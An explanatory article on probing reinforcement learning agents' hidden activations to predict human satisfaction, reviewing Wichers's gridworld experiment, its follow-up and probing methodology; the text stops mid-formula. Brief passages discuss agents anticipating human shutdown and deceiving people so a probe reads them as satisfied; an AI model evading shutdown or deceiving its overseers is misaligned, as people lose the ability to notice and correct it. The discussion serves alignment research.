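# Probing a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Hidden Activations for Human Preference Satisfaction

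## What the probe predicts and why an agent might hold the answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. Many environments contain people, whose preferences are hard to write as a reward formula.

Some researchers look for human preferences inside the agent. If a person's satisfaction affects the reward, the agent's neural network may come to represent that satisfaction even though nobody trained it to. A small second network, the probe, could then learn to predict satisfaction from the agent's hidden activations, using only a few examples. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, proposed this method and tried it on a simulated human in a simple grid world.

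### Agents, hidden activations and probes

Wichers used a deep Q-network (DQN). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced this design and used it to play video games from the pixels on the screen. A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action available in a given state. The Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some random moves that help it explore.

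Training draws moves at random from a store of past experience. For each move, it compares the network's estimate with a target, which is the reward that followed plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference. The network receives no description of the game's objects or rules, so anything it represents about them is learned from pixels and score.

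Between the input and the Q-values lie several inner layers. The numbers that an inner layer computes for a state are its hidden activations, and each single number is a unit. In the Atari network the last inner layer has 256 units, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

Q(s, a) = w_a · h(s) + b_a

Here h(s) stands for the 256 activations in state s, and w_a and b_a are the weights and the constant for action a. Everything that affects the network's ranking of the actions has to pass through those 256 numbers.

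A probe takes h(s) as its input and outputs a score. The agent's weights stay fixed while the probe learns, so training the probe cannot add anything to the agent. The term comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where each probe is a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of all the units. A network probe is a small neural network that can pick up patterns no weighted sum captures. The simplest alternative, a single-unit readout, uses the value of one unit directly as the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, suggests that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable than unsupervised searches when a researcher is looking for a specific concept.

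A person has to supply examples of satisfaction. A satisfaction label marks a state "yes" if the human's preferences are met in it and "no" if they aren't. In Wichers's gridworld, the agent collects apples, a simulated human becomes angry if the agent takes too many, and the agent can switch on an electric fence that scares the human away. The label is "no" when the human is angry or the fence has scared them away, and "yes" otherwise.

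### Scoring a probe with AUC

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the usual measure of how well a probe's scores separate satisfied from unsatisfied states. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn satisfied state scores higher than a randomly drawn unsatisfied one, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a probe gives two satisfied states the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsatisfied states 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a satisfied state with an unsatisfied one. The satisfied state scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

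AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75. It also doesn't require a cut-off between "satisfied" and "unsatisfied", whereas accuracy does. With the same four scores, a cut-off of 0.3 classifies three states correctly and a cut-off of 0.45 only two. Accuracy can also mislead when one label is much more common. If 90 of 100 states are satisfied, a predictor that gives every state the same high score is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

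### Reward models and the cost of labels

The established way to bring human preferences into an agent's training is to learn the reward itself from human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network called a reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If the rewards in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers A is

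exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices. Meanwhile, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the predicted reward in place of a real one.

Human time limits this method. Agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the average comparison took a person three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues therefore sought feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They collected 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took people between 30 minutes and five hours. A label on a single state would probably be less useful than a comparison of clips, since on the robot tasks single frames required significantly more comparisons than clips to reach the same results.

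Still, labels are not always expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. That estimate is for untrained people judging simple games. Saving labels matters more where each judgement needs an expert or takes a long time. Wichers also wanted a predictor that generalises well from little data because agents can exploit a reward model's errors.

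### Why the agent might already track satisfaction

Wichers's argument assumes that the human's state affects the agent's reward. In the gridworld, an angry human takes apples back, which lowers the agent's reward. The fence prevents this but reduces the reward at every step, so the best strategy is to switch it on only when the human is about to become angry. Wichers argues that because people can switch off agents in the real world, even an agent whose goals conflict with theirs would have to anticipate when they will do it. The assumption is false in environments where nothing the human does can raise or lower the reward, so the argument doesn't apply there.

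Given that dependence, the agent must track the human's state to get high reward. For a DQN, this has a short proof. If a state in which the human is calm and one in which the human is about to turn angry produce identical activations in the last inner layer, the formula for Q(s, a) gives them identical Q-values, so the agent takes the same action in both. But the best action differs between them, so the agent loses reward in at least one. An agent that loses very little reward must therefore give the two states different activations.

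Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They consider two environments that look the same to the agent at some state but require different actions there, as might happen with a patient human and an impatient one. Suppose every near-optimal agent reaches that state, a wrong action there lowers total reward by at least 10 units, and the agent's total reward is within 1 unit of the best achievable. If discounting is negligible, the distributions of the agent's memory in the two environments must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

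The same theorem doesn't require the agent's memory to distinguish the two environments if one action works well in both. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) derives similar requirements for agents that do well only on average, with the same limit, since no theorem can force an agent to distinguish situations that its tasks never test. So the agent has to track the human only in as much detail as it needs to choose its own actions.

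*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment changes, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. For an agent that performs optimally on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the recovered probability of a fifty-fifty event is off by at most 0.1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents. People's reactions are part of the environment, so these results appear to imply that a sufficiently general agent must model them too.

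A DQN, however, is not a general agent, because it learns to maximise one score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on one Atari game could not play another well. The theorem also concerns an agent's choices, not the contents of any particular layer. Support for probing a DQN therefore comes from the simpler argument from differing actions.

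Wichers also notes that an agent passes through far more states than people could label. Mnih and colleagues trained on 10 million frames, about 1,800 times the number of comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game. Because the score requires no human effort, the agent's network has had far more opportunity than any predictor trained on human labels to learn which features of a state matter.

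A probe on the activations should therefore need fewer labels than a predictor built from scratch. A DQN computes its activations from its input, so a good enough predictor could work out from the input anything a probe can predict from the activations. Any advantage would come from giving the probe an easier problem. The Atari network condenses 28,224 pixel values into 256 units. If one unit, or a simple combination of several, already rises and falls with satisfaction, a few dozen labels might be enough to find it.

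The short proof establishes that the activations differ between a calm human and one about to turn angry, but it doesn't guarantee that the difference takes such a convenient form. The difference could still be mixed with information about everything else on the screen, so experiments are needed to tell whether a probe reduces the number of labels needed. In Wichers's gridworld, the probe outperformed a predictor trained on the image.

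### Predicting what people do and knowing what they want

The main objection is that every step of this argument concerns the human's behaviour, while the label records the human's satisfaction. The agent loses reward when the human takes apples, whatever the human feels, so once it can predict the taking, it has no further use for knowing whether the human is satisfied. Behaviour and satisfaction may diverge in the gridworld when the fence has just scared the human off. The human then counts as unsatisfied but, for the moment, threatens the apples no more than a satisfied human would. If both situations call for the same next action, the reward does not push the agent to represent them differently.

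Predicting behaviour more accurately also does not eventually yield knowledge of preferences. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on reward models, makes this point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to extract a reasonable account of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. It is still unsolved because people make mistakes and the table does not mark which entries are mistakes, so a model that fits the table perfectly will reproduce them.

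*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a formal version of this. It treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns: a reward function, which captures what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A person who always takes the apples back may want apples and choose well. A person who hates apples and reliably chooses the worst available action would do the same, and so would someone with no preferences who follows a fixed routine.

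Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their preferences, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. The exact opposite of the person's true preferences is therefore about as simple a hypothesis as the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs normative assumptions about what counts as wanting something or making a mistake, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

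A probe's labels supply such assumptions, because someone who marks a state as unsatisfied makes a judgement that behaviour alone does not settle. But the probe can only learn what the activations contain. If they contain a forecast of apple-taking and nothing closer to satisfaction, the probe will learn the forecast, and it will score well wherever the forecast and the labels agree.

In some settings they agree almost everywhere, so the objection is much weaker there. Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right, such as driving from one place to another. Wichers's simulated human is an even clearer case. It gets angry when the agent has taken too many apples, and when it is angry, it takes them back, so predicting when it will take apples is nearly the same task as detecting its anger.

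The reply fails once people stop acting on their dissatisfaction, or act on it badly. Christiano's examples are designing a city and running a company, where the consequences of a choice reach far beyond any simple domain. The agent can also cause this failure. The fence is a small-scale example, since it stops the human from acting on anger but leaves the reason for the anger in place.

Shutdown, Wichers's own real-world example, has the same weakness. People switch off an agent when they notice that something is wrong, so the agent needs to forecast whether they will notice. A person the agent has deceived is as unlikely to switch it off as a satisfied one, so a probe could give both the same high score.

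## The 2020 gridworld experiment and its follow-up

Wichers's simulated human acts on its anger, so the gridworld experiment could address the narrower question of whether a probe on the agent's activations predicts satisfaction better than a network that learns from the image, when each gets 50 labelled states.

### The gridworld and the agent

The upper part of the gridworld shows the simulated human and the apples the agent has collected. The lower part contains the agent and its buttons. The agent can move left, move right or press the button beneath it. One button collects apples, and another switches on the electric fence, which stays on until it scares the human away from an apple.

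The agent receives the scene as an image, with horizontal stripes for the human, vertical stripes for the collected apples and a checkerboard background. Wichers randomised the colours and the positions of the buttons and apples, so a predictor could not succeed by memorising a colour or a location. Each episode ends after a random number of steps, and the state includes the number of steps remaining.

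Wichers trained DQN agents with various settings and used the agents that earned the most reward. This choice suits the argument from differing actions, which applies only to agents that play well. The probe took the last hidden layer's activations on a random sample of states and predicted the satisfaction label, coded as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes".

Before the final test, Wichers used random search to choose settings for each method. He trained each candidate on 50 labelled states, tested it on 100 others, and averaged its score over four different splits of the data. He then trained and tested the best version of each method in ten more rounds, with 50 training states and 500 validation states. For the methods that use activations, he repeated these rounds on the four best agents and averaged the results.

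The figure of 50 labels therefore excludes at least 100 more used to choose the settings. Anyone applying the method to real people would have to collect those too. The image predictor went through the same search, so the extra labels don't favour the activations in the comparison.

### Results and baselines

These are the AUC scores Wichers reports. A dash marks a combination that Wichers did not run or that makes no sense. "No penalty" marks a version of the gridworld in which the agent loses nothing when the human takes apples.

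| Input to the predictor | Network | Best single value | Reduction, then network | Reduction, then single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Image | 0.80 | – | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Q-values | 0.79 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Autoencoder | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| No penalty: hidden activations | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| No penalty: image | 0.78 | – | 0.56 | 0.50 |

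The network probe reached 0.93 and the best single unit 0.88, so one unit was already enough to beat every other kind of input.

The image row is the observation baseline. For it, Wichers trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. It scored 0.80, meaning it ranked an unsatisfied state above a satisfied one in about 20% of pairs, compared with about 7% for the probe on the activations.

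The Q-value row tests whether the probe needs more than the agent's estimates of its own future reward. The agent computes its Q-values from the last layer's activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack. A network trained on just the three Q-values, one for each possible action, scored 0.79, well below the probe's 0.93. Much of the information the probe used was therefore either missing from the Q-values or much harder to find there. This is probably partly because Q-values depend on many things. An agent with few steps left can earn little further reward, so its Q-values are low whether or not the human is angry, which makes low Q-values a poor sign of anger.

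An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Wichers included one to check whether any compact description of the scene would help a predictor as much as the agent's activations do. A viewer could count the apples in the reconstructions, so the compressed numbers contained at least some of what determines the human's mood. Yet a network trained on those numbers scored 0.60, worse than one trained on the raw image. Wichers trained four autoencoders and reported the best, which makes the low score more convincing. An autoencoder has to preserve whatever the picture contains, including the random colours and button positions, and 50 labels were apparently too few to separate the human's mood from the rest.

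Wichers also tried to use about 20,000 unlabelled states. One approach was dimensionality reduction, which combines the units' activations into a smaller set of values for the probe to use. A common version, principal component analysis, uses the weighted sums that preserve the most variation in the data. Dimensionality reduction slightly lowered the main agents' scores, to 0.92 for the network and 0.87 for the best single value. The only score in the table that improved was for a single value from the no-penalty agents, which rose from 0.73 to 0.76.

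Dimensionality reduction lowered the image predictor's score from 0.80 to 0.54, plausibly because random colours account for most of the variation between images, so a method that keeps the largest variations keeps the colours and loses the mood. The predictor based on the agent's activations still worked after the same reduction, which suggests that satisfaction, or something close to it, accounts for a good share of the variation in those activations.

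The other approach, clustering, groups similar activations and gives each group the label that most of its labelled members have. Early results were unpromising, so Wichers dropped it and reports no scores for it.

### The agent that loses nothing to the human

The comparison with the no-penalty agents is the best evidence that the agent learned about the human because it needed to. The other baselines don't rule out a simpler explanation. A network that plays a game for a long time learns to detect stripes, apples and buttons, and these features could help a probe with almost any task, even one unrelated to what the agent needed to know about the human.

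The no-penalty agents also learned to earn a reward from images of apples and an easily angered human, but they could ignore the human without losing reward. A probe on their activations scored 0.79, against 0.78 for one on the images from their version of the gridworld. General visual features therefore added about 0.01 and do not fully explain the advantage of 0.13, which appeared only when the human's behaviour affected the reward. The best single unit also scored lower in the no-penalty agents, at 0.73 rather than 0.88.

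The image scores from the two versions were similar (0.80 and 0.78), which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the labels were harder to predict without the penalty.

But removing the penalty also changes what the agent does. An agent that loses no reward to the human has no reason to give up reward for the fence, so it would rarely scare the human away. Almost all of its unsatisfied states would then contain angry humans, while the main agents' unsatisfied states would also include frightened ones. The similar image scores show that a CNN classified the two mixtures about equally well, but a probe on activations might not. Probing both kinds of agent on the same set of images would remove this doubt.

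A score of 0.79 is also well above chance, even though the no-penalty agents had no use for the information. Much of what is in the image reaches the last layer whether or not the agent needs it. A researcher who probed only those agents, with no image baseline, might have concluded that they too had learned the human's preferences.

Wichers gives averages without error bars, so the table does not show how much the scores varied between runs. If the 500 validation states split evenly between the two labels, the standard error from sampling them is about 0.02 for a single AUC near 0.8. The choice of training states and differences between agents add to that error, while averaging over ten rounds reduces it. A gap of 0.13 is probably too large to be chance, but the gap of 0.01 between the probe with and without dimensionality reduction could easily be due to chance.

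### The AI Safety Camp follow-up

Wichers continued the work with Riccardo Volpato, Mislav Jurić and Arun Raja at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams do research projects. They wanted to try more ways of extracting preferences and to test the idea in more environments. They published the results as *Extraction of human preferences 👨→🤖* (2021) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research.

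For their main method, they took part of the agent's network, added new layers on top and trained the result on the labels. They call this "agent fine-tuning", which usually means adjusting the existing weights too. But they describe the agent's hidden states as the input features, which suggests that the copied layers stayed fixed and the new layers worked as a network probe.

Another method was to search for a subnetwork, a subset of the agent's own weights that predicts satisfaction once the others are removed. Training gives each weight a score for its usefulness to the prediction, and the scores determine which weights stay. The team also tried reduced activations again and compared all the methods with a CNN trained on the observations. As in the earlier experiment, each method had 50 training examples and 500 validation examples, and the AUC scores are averages over ten runs.

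| Method | Gridworld | VizDoom |
|---|---|---|
| New layers on the agent's network | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| CNN on observations | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Reduced activations | 0.82 | – |
| Subnetwork of the agent | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In the gridworld, the advantage over the observation baseline shrank from 0.13 to 0.02, mostly because the baseline improved. The CNN's score was 0.09 higher than in the 2020 paper, while the score for the agent's activations was 0.02 lower. If the task was the same, the original CNN scored well below what a CNN can reach with 50 images, and much of the original advantage came from a weak baseline. Without error bars, a gap of 0.02 is too small to count as evidence of any advantage.

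The task may not have been the same, though, because the two accounts of the gridworld describe the fence differently. In the 2020 paper, the agent switches it on to keep an angry human away from the apples. In the follow-up, the human switches it on to punish the agent for collecting too many apples, and the agent is supposed to learn to stop just before that happens. Wichers, Volpato and colleagues present this as the gridworld from the earlier paper, so either the environment had changed or one of the descriptions is wrong.

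In the 2020 version, the best agent lets the human become angry and then frightens it off, while in the later version the best agent keeps the human content. The labels would also differ, since an agent without a fence cannot frighten the human. The rise in the CNN's score could therefore come from better training or from an easier task, and the published results don't show which.

The second environment was VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. The agent could move left or right and fire a weapon. A monster stood in for the human, and the scene also contained an infected marine. The label recorded whether the monster was attacking the agent or the marine. The new layers on the agent's network and the CNN both scored 0.82.

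This label has less to do with satisfaction than the one in the gridworld. It records the monster's behaviour, specifically whom it is attacking, and not whether it has what it wants. Wichers, Volpato and colleagues call the label a human preference, but even a perfect score would have shown only that the agent tracks the monster's target. An agent has an obvious reason to track whether something is attacking it, so the lack of any advantage is more surprising.

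Neither environment had a no-penalty agent in this round, so the VizDoom result has at least two explanations. The agent may have represented the monster's target no more conveniently than the image does, or it may have used a more convenient form that 50 labels were too few to find. A no-penalty agent would show whether the reward had changed the activations at all, though it would not fully separate these explanations.

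The team had also begun setting up experiments in the strategy game StarCraft II. Training an agent there was unstable and needed a lot of computing power, and after the VizDoom results they decided not to continue. They concluded that methods that build on what the agent has learned did no better than the baseline in VizDoom when training data was limited, and that the research direction did not seem promising. Wichers's larger plan, to retrain the agent with the extracted preferences as its reward, remained untested.

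### Environments that are too easy or too hard

A reader commenting on the post suggested an explanation for the shrinking advantage. Some preferences, perhaps including the rule against taking too many apples, may be so easy to learn from observations that the agent's activations add nothing. Others may be so hard that the agent doesn't learn them either; the reader's example was judging how sublime a haiku is. Activations would help only between these extremes, where the agent has learned a distinction that a predictor trained on observations misses. The reader asked why the team thought their environments fell in this middle range.

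Jurić agreed with the idea and thought the gridworld was probably too easy. He said the team had mostly chosen environments and preferences by intuition, then adjusted them based on the results. One of the others, he thought Volpato, had suggested studying which environments lead an agent to learn human preferences by default. Jurić saw that as a direction for someone else to build on.

The reader's idea fits the gridworld reasonably well, because the CNN scored 0.89 there, which left little room for the activations to do better. It fits VizDoom less well. If the task had been too easy, the CNN would have scored close to 1, and if it had been too hard, both methods would have scored close to 0.5. Both scored 0.82, so the activations had plenty of room to do better than the CNN but did not.

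The idea could also be used to excuse every failure, because anyone can call an environment too easy or too hard after seeing the result. To test it, a researcher would have to predict in advance where the activations will help. The researcher could vary a single gridworld, for instance by making the human's anger depend on an increasingly long history of events. If the idea is right, the activations' advantage over observations should rise as the task gets harder for a CNN, then fall once the task becomes too hard for the agent itself. The researcher would also need to vary the number of labels, since a task that is hard with 50 labels may be easy with 5,000.

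### Later experiments

Later studies have repeated parts of this design, but not its interesting combination of a satisfaction label, a few dozen examples and a comparison with observations. The closest parallel to the no-penalty control is in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025). They trained agents to play Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two players prepare and serve soup. Each agent met many partners, some quick at preparing ingredients and others quick at serving, and had an extra action that assigned the partner to one of the two jobs. The agents had a memory that carried over from step to step, and their training did not reward them for modelling the partner.

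Linear probes on that memory could predict how fast a partner was at each job, and their accuracy rose during an episode as the agent saw more of the partner. The probes were significantly less accurate for agents that could not assign the jobs. This matches Wichers's result that an agent encodes less about the other party when it has less use for the information. Mon-Williams and colleagues also noticed that if they made the agent itself too fast, it settled on a strategy that ignored the partner's abilities.

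One result doesn't fit the explanation as well. Agents trained with a single partner had never needed to tell partners apart, yet they encoded partner speed better than agents that had met many partners but could not direct them. The ability to direct a partner seems to have mattered more than the variety of partners. The study also measured the partner's skill rather than satisfaction, and it compared its probes with ones trained on random numbers, so it can't show whether a predictor trained on the agent's observations would have done as well.

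*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) challenges Wichers's premise more directly. It studies tasks where the agent has to keep track of the state of a hidden machine, which changes in response to a sequence of symbols. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the machine finishes in a winning state. In the simplest task, the agent wins if the sequence contains an even number of 1s, so it has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. Allchin could calculate the best achievable reward exactly, and used a linear probe to check whether the agent's activations encoded the machine's state.

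The agents often did not encode the state. Agents trained with a weak algorithm on the odd-or-even task won 66% as often as the best possible player, about the same as random play (67%), and the probe did no better than always guessing the most common state. The same kind of network learned to track the state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the right answers, so it was large enough for the task. A stronger algorithm raised the reward to about 80% of the best possible, but its agents still encoded the state only partially.

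The hardest machines were those in which no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same next state. If an agent loses track of such a machine's state, no sequence of symbols can force the machine into a known one. Allchin tested agents on 103 new machines of this kind, and in 86 cases the activations did not encode the state well enough to pass.

These failures do not contradict the proof that a near-optimal agent must distinguish states that call for different actions. An agent may fail to learn information it needs to perform well. Most of the failures came with poor reward, and Allchin found that agents rarely earned high reward without encoding the state. On a task where the sequence had to form a binary number divisible by three, five times as much training raised the reward from 51% to 95% of the best possible, and the probe's accuracy also rose.

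Anyone repeating Wichers's experiment should therefore consider measuring how close the agent comes to the best achievable reward before probing it. Wichers chose the highest-scoring agents but doesn't report that comparison, and neither does the follow-up, so the VizDoom agent may not have played well enough to need the information. Other researchers have studied the same question in language models. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) identified the reply a person preferred in 61.5% of pairs with a linear probe and 64.9% with a small network.

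## Collecting activations and labels and training the probe

A probing experiment starts with an agent whose reward depends on the other party. Without that dependence, the probe may score well only because the activations retain information from the input, as with Wichers's no-penalty agents. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) studied a simple case in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, with other trained agents in place of a human.

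### Choosing the agent

In their task, three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks. The reward is highest when each landmark has a different agent on it, and collisions lower the reward. An agent that can predict where the other two will go can head for the remaining landmark.

Each agent receives 14 numbers: its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. They then trained linear probes on one agent's activations to predict which landmark each other agent would cover at the end of the episode. They trained a separate probe for each time step and held out a random quarter of the episodes for testing.

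Probes on the first hidden layer were 50 to 70% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. Their accuracy was above chance even at the first step and rose as the episode went on. Linear probes on the second hidden layer and on the 14 input numbers were less accurate, and probes on the agent's chosen actions were no more accurate than guessing.

The first layer contains only information from those 14 numbers, but in a form that a weighted sum can use. Some of the gain may come from size alone, since a linear probe can combine 128 units instead of 14 inputs. Each probe also had 3,000 training episodes, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would do with only 50 labels.

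A reward that depends on the other party is not always enough, because agents can cooperate with their usual partners out of habit. Matiisen and colleagues found that agents trained in the standard way each settled on a favourite landmark. The researchers then paired one trained agent with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The three agents covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when the free landmark was the trained agent's favourite, but in only 5% and 2% when it was one of the other two.

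To break these habits, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents before each episode, so an agent couldn't learn which part of its input described which partner. The 50 to 70% accuracy comes from these shuffled agents. For the same reason, a simulated human should vary between episodes. If it always became angry at the same step, an agent could learn when to switch on the fence without representing the human.

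### Choosing the layer

Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer scored lower because it is more involved in choosing an action and loses some information about the other agents. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, where they probed driving models for the positions of nearby vehicles one to four seconds later. In a model trained to imitate recorded drivers, an earlier layer gave better predictions than a later one. Both layers gave better predictions than the raw input, but all the predictions were weak.

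Longer training may strengthen the effect. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer network that had learned to predict sequences of behaviour, and linear probes for the unstated goals behind those sequences. The probes close to the output became less accurate once the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

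Later layers do not always lose information, though. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict the future moves and pushes of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and found little difference between the agent's three layers. An agent needs this information to choose its next action, which may be why it is still present in the last layer.

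Wichers probed only the last hidden layer. If a frightened human and a contented one call for the same next action, the difference between them may be represented only in an earlier layer, so it makes sense to try several layers. The layer has to be chosen using labelled states that are not in the final test set, because picking the layer with the best test score makes that score too high.

### Recording the states

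In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) trained the agent, froze its weights and then trained the probe, which is the usual order. If the agent kept learning, its activations would change and a probe fitted to the old ones might stop working.

For each state, the researcher should save the activations, the raw observation needed for the observation baseline, and the episode number needed for splitting the data. The researcher should also save the agent's action and the state of the fence, which help show what else the probe might be using.

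A good agent may rarely leave the human angry, so recording only its normal play may yield few unsatisfied states. To get more varied frames, Anand, Racah and colleagues recorded some of the data for *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) from a trained agent that took a random action 20% of the time. Random actions would also produce more angry humans in the gridworld, but the sample would be less like the agent's normal play.

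### Defining the satisfaction label

A satisfaction label must specify a time as well as a condition. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag, a team game, and probed them for the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. Applying these questions to the distant and recent past, the present and the future produced 200 labels, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?"

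In Wichers's gridworld, the best agent switches on the fence just before the human becomes angry, but the label records whether the human is angry now. A label for "angry within the next five steps" would be closer to the information the agent needs. This label takes no extra work in a simulation, but with real people, someone would have to see what happened next before labelling each state.

Other things in the gridworld also vary with the label. When the human is unsatisfied, the agent has usually collected many apples, and the fence may be on or may have just turned off. The agent's intention to press the fence button also correlates with the label, since a good agent forms it shortly before the human gets angry. A probe that detects this intention could score well, but it would be predicting the agent's next move. If further training changed how the agent used the fence, the probe would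 start to misclassify the human's satisfaction.

Probes pick up such correlates easily. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a standard linear probe will give some weight to features that are merely correlated with its label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a probe can be when it learns only from correlates. They trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, from an image classifier's activations. For each kind, they then collected images in which the probe had wrongly detected the object and trained a second probe to recognise those images. The second probes were trained without any examples of the objects themselves, but still detected them with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original probes.

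The researcher can test the probe on states where a correlate is constant. If the AUC stays high among states with the fence off, the probe is not just detecting the fence. The researcher can also look for states where the correlate and the label disagree, such as those where the agent switched on the fence far too early and the human is still content. Some correlates are impossible to remove this way. Wichers's human gets angry because the agent takes too many apples, so no set of labels from that gridworld can fully separate anger from the number of apples.

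### Balancing the labels

The landmark task also shows how much uneven labels can inflate a probe's score. Matiisen and colleagues counted the episodes in which the standard agents covered all three landmarks, one each. The third agent was at the third landmark in 99% of these episodes, and each of the other two was at the landmark it covered most often in about 75%. A probe could therefore predict the third agent's destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The proper baseline for its score is the share of the most common label, not the 33% expected from random guessing.

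Bush and colleagues had a similar problem because the Sokoban agent never steps on many of the squares, so they used the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a label combines the proportion of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the proportion of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In the earlier example of 90 satisfied states out of 100, a probe that always predicts "satisfied" has a macro F1 of only 0.47.

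No measure can make up for a shortage of examples. If 5% of states are unsatisfied, a random sample of 50 contains two or three of them on average, and about one sample in 13 contains none. Jaderberg and colleagues used balanced logistic regression, a linear method that gives the rarer label more weight in training. This helps when there are thousands of rare examples, but with only two, the extra weight makes the probe depend heavily on the particular features of those two states.

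Labelling about 25 states of each kind is better. This is easy in a simulation, where the program already has every label. With real people, the researcher has to guess which states are worth showing them, perhaps by choosing moments when the agent's reward suddenly dropped. The sample would then contain too many cases of visible anger that lowered the reward and too few of quiet dissatisfaction, where what a person wants is hardest to infer from behaviour.

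### Splitting by episode

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. If a researcher puts a random quarter of all frames in the test set, a test frame from the middle of an episode has only a 1 in 16 chance of having both its neighbours in the test set too. About 94% of these test frames would therefore have a near copy in the training set, usually with the same label. A probe could score well by memorising the training frames and matching each test frame to the most similar one.

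The solution is to assign whole episodes to either training or testing, as Matiisen and colleagues and Jaderberg and colleagues did. Bush and colleagues went further and tested their probes on a separate set of Sokoban levels. If the colours stay the same throughout an episode and the human is angry for most of it, a probe can learn to associate those colours with anger. Splitting by episode also keeps the probe from using that association on other states from the same episode during testing. In a study with real people, all the states that involve one person should go on the same side of the split, as should language model preference pairs that share a prompt.

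Wichers sampled states at random and doesn't say whether the split kept episodes together. If the sample came from a very large number of episodes, few of the states would have been neighbours, so little information would have leaked between the training and test sets. Any leak would also have helped the image predictor, but not necessarily by the same amount.

For the same reason, 50 labels from 50 different episodes give the probe much more to learn from than 50 labels from two episodes.

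### The network probe

A network probe with one hidden layer computes

p = sigmoid(w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

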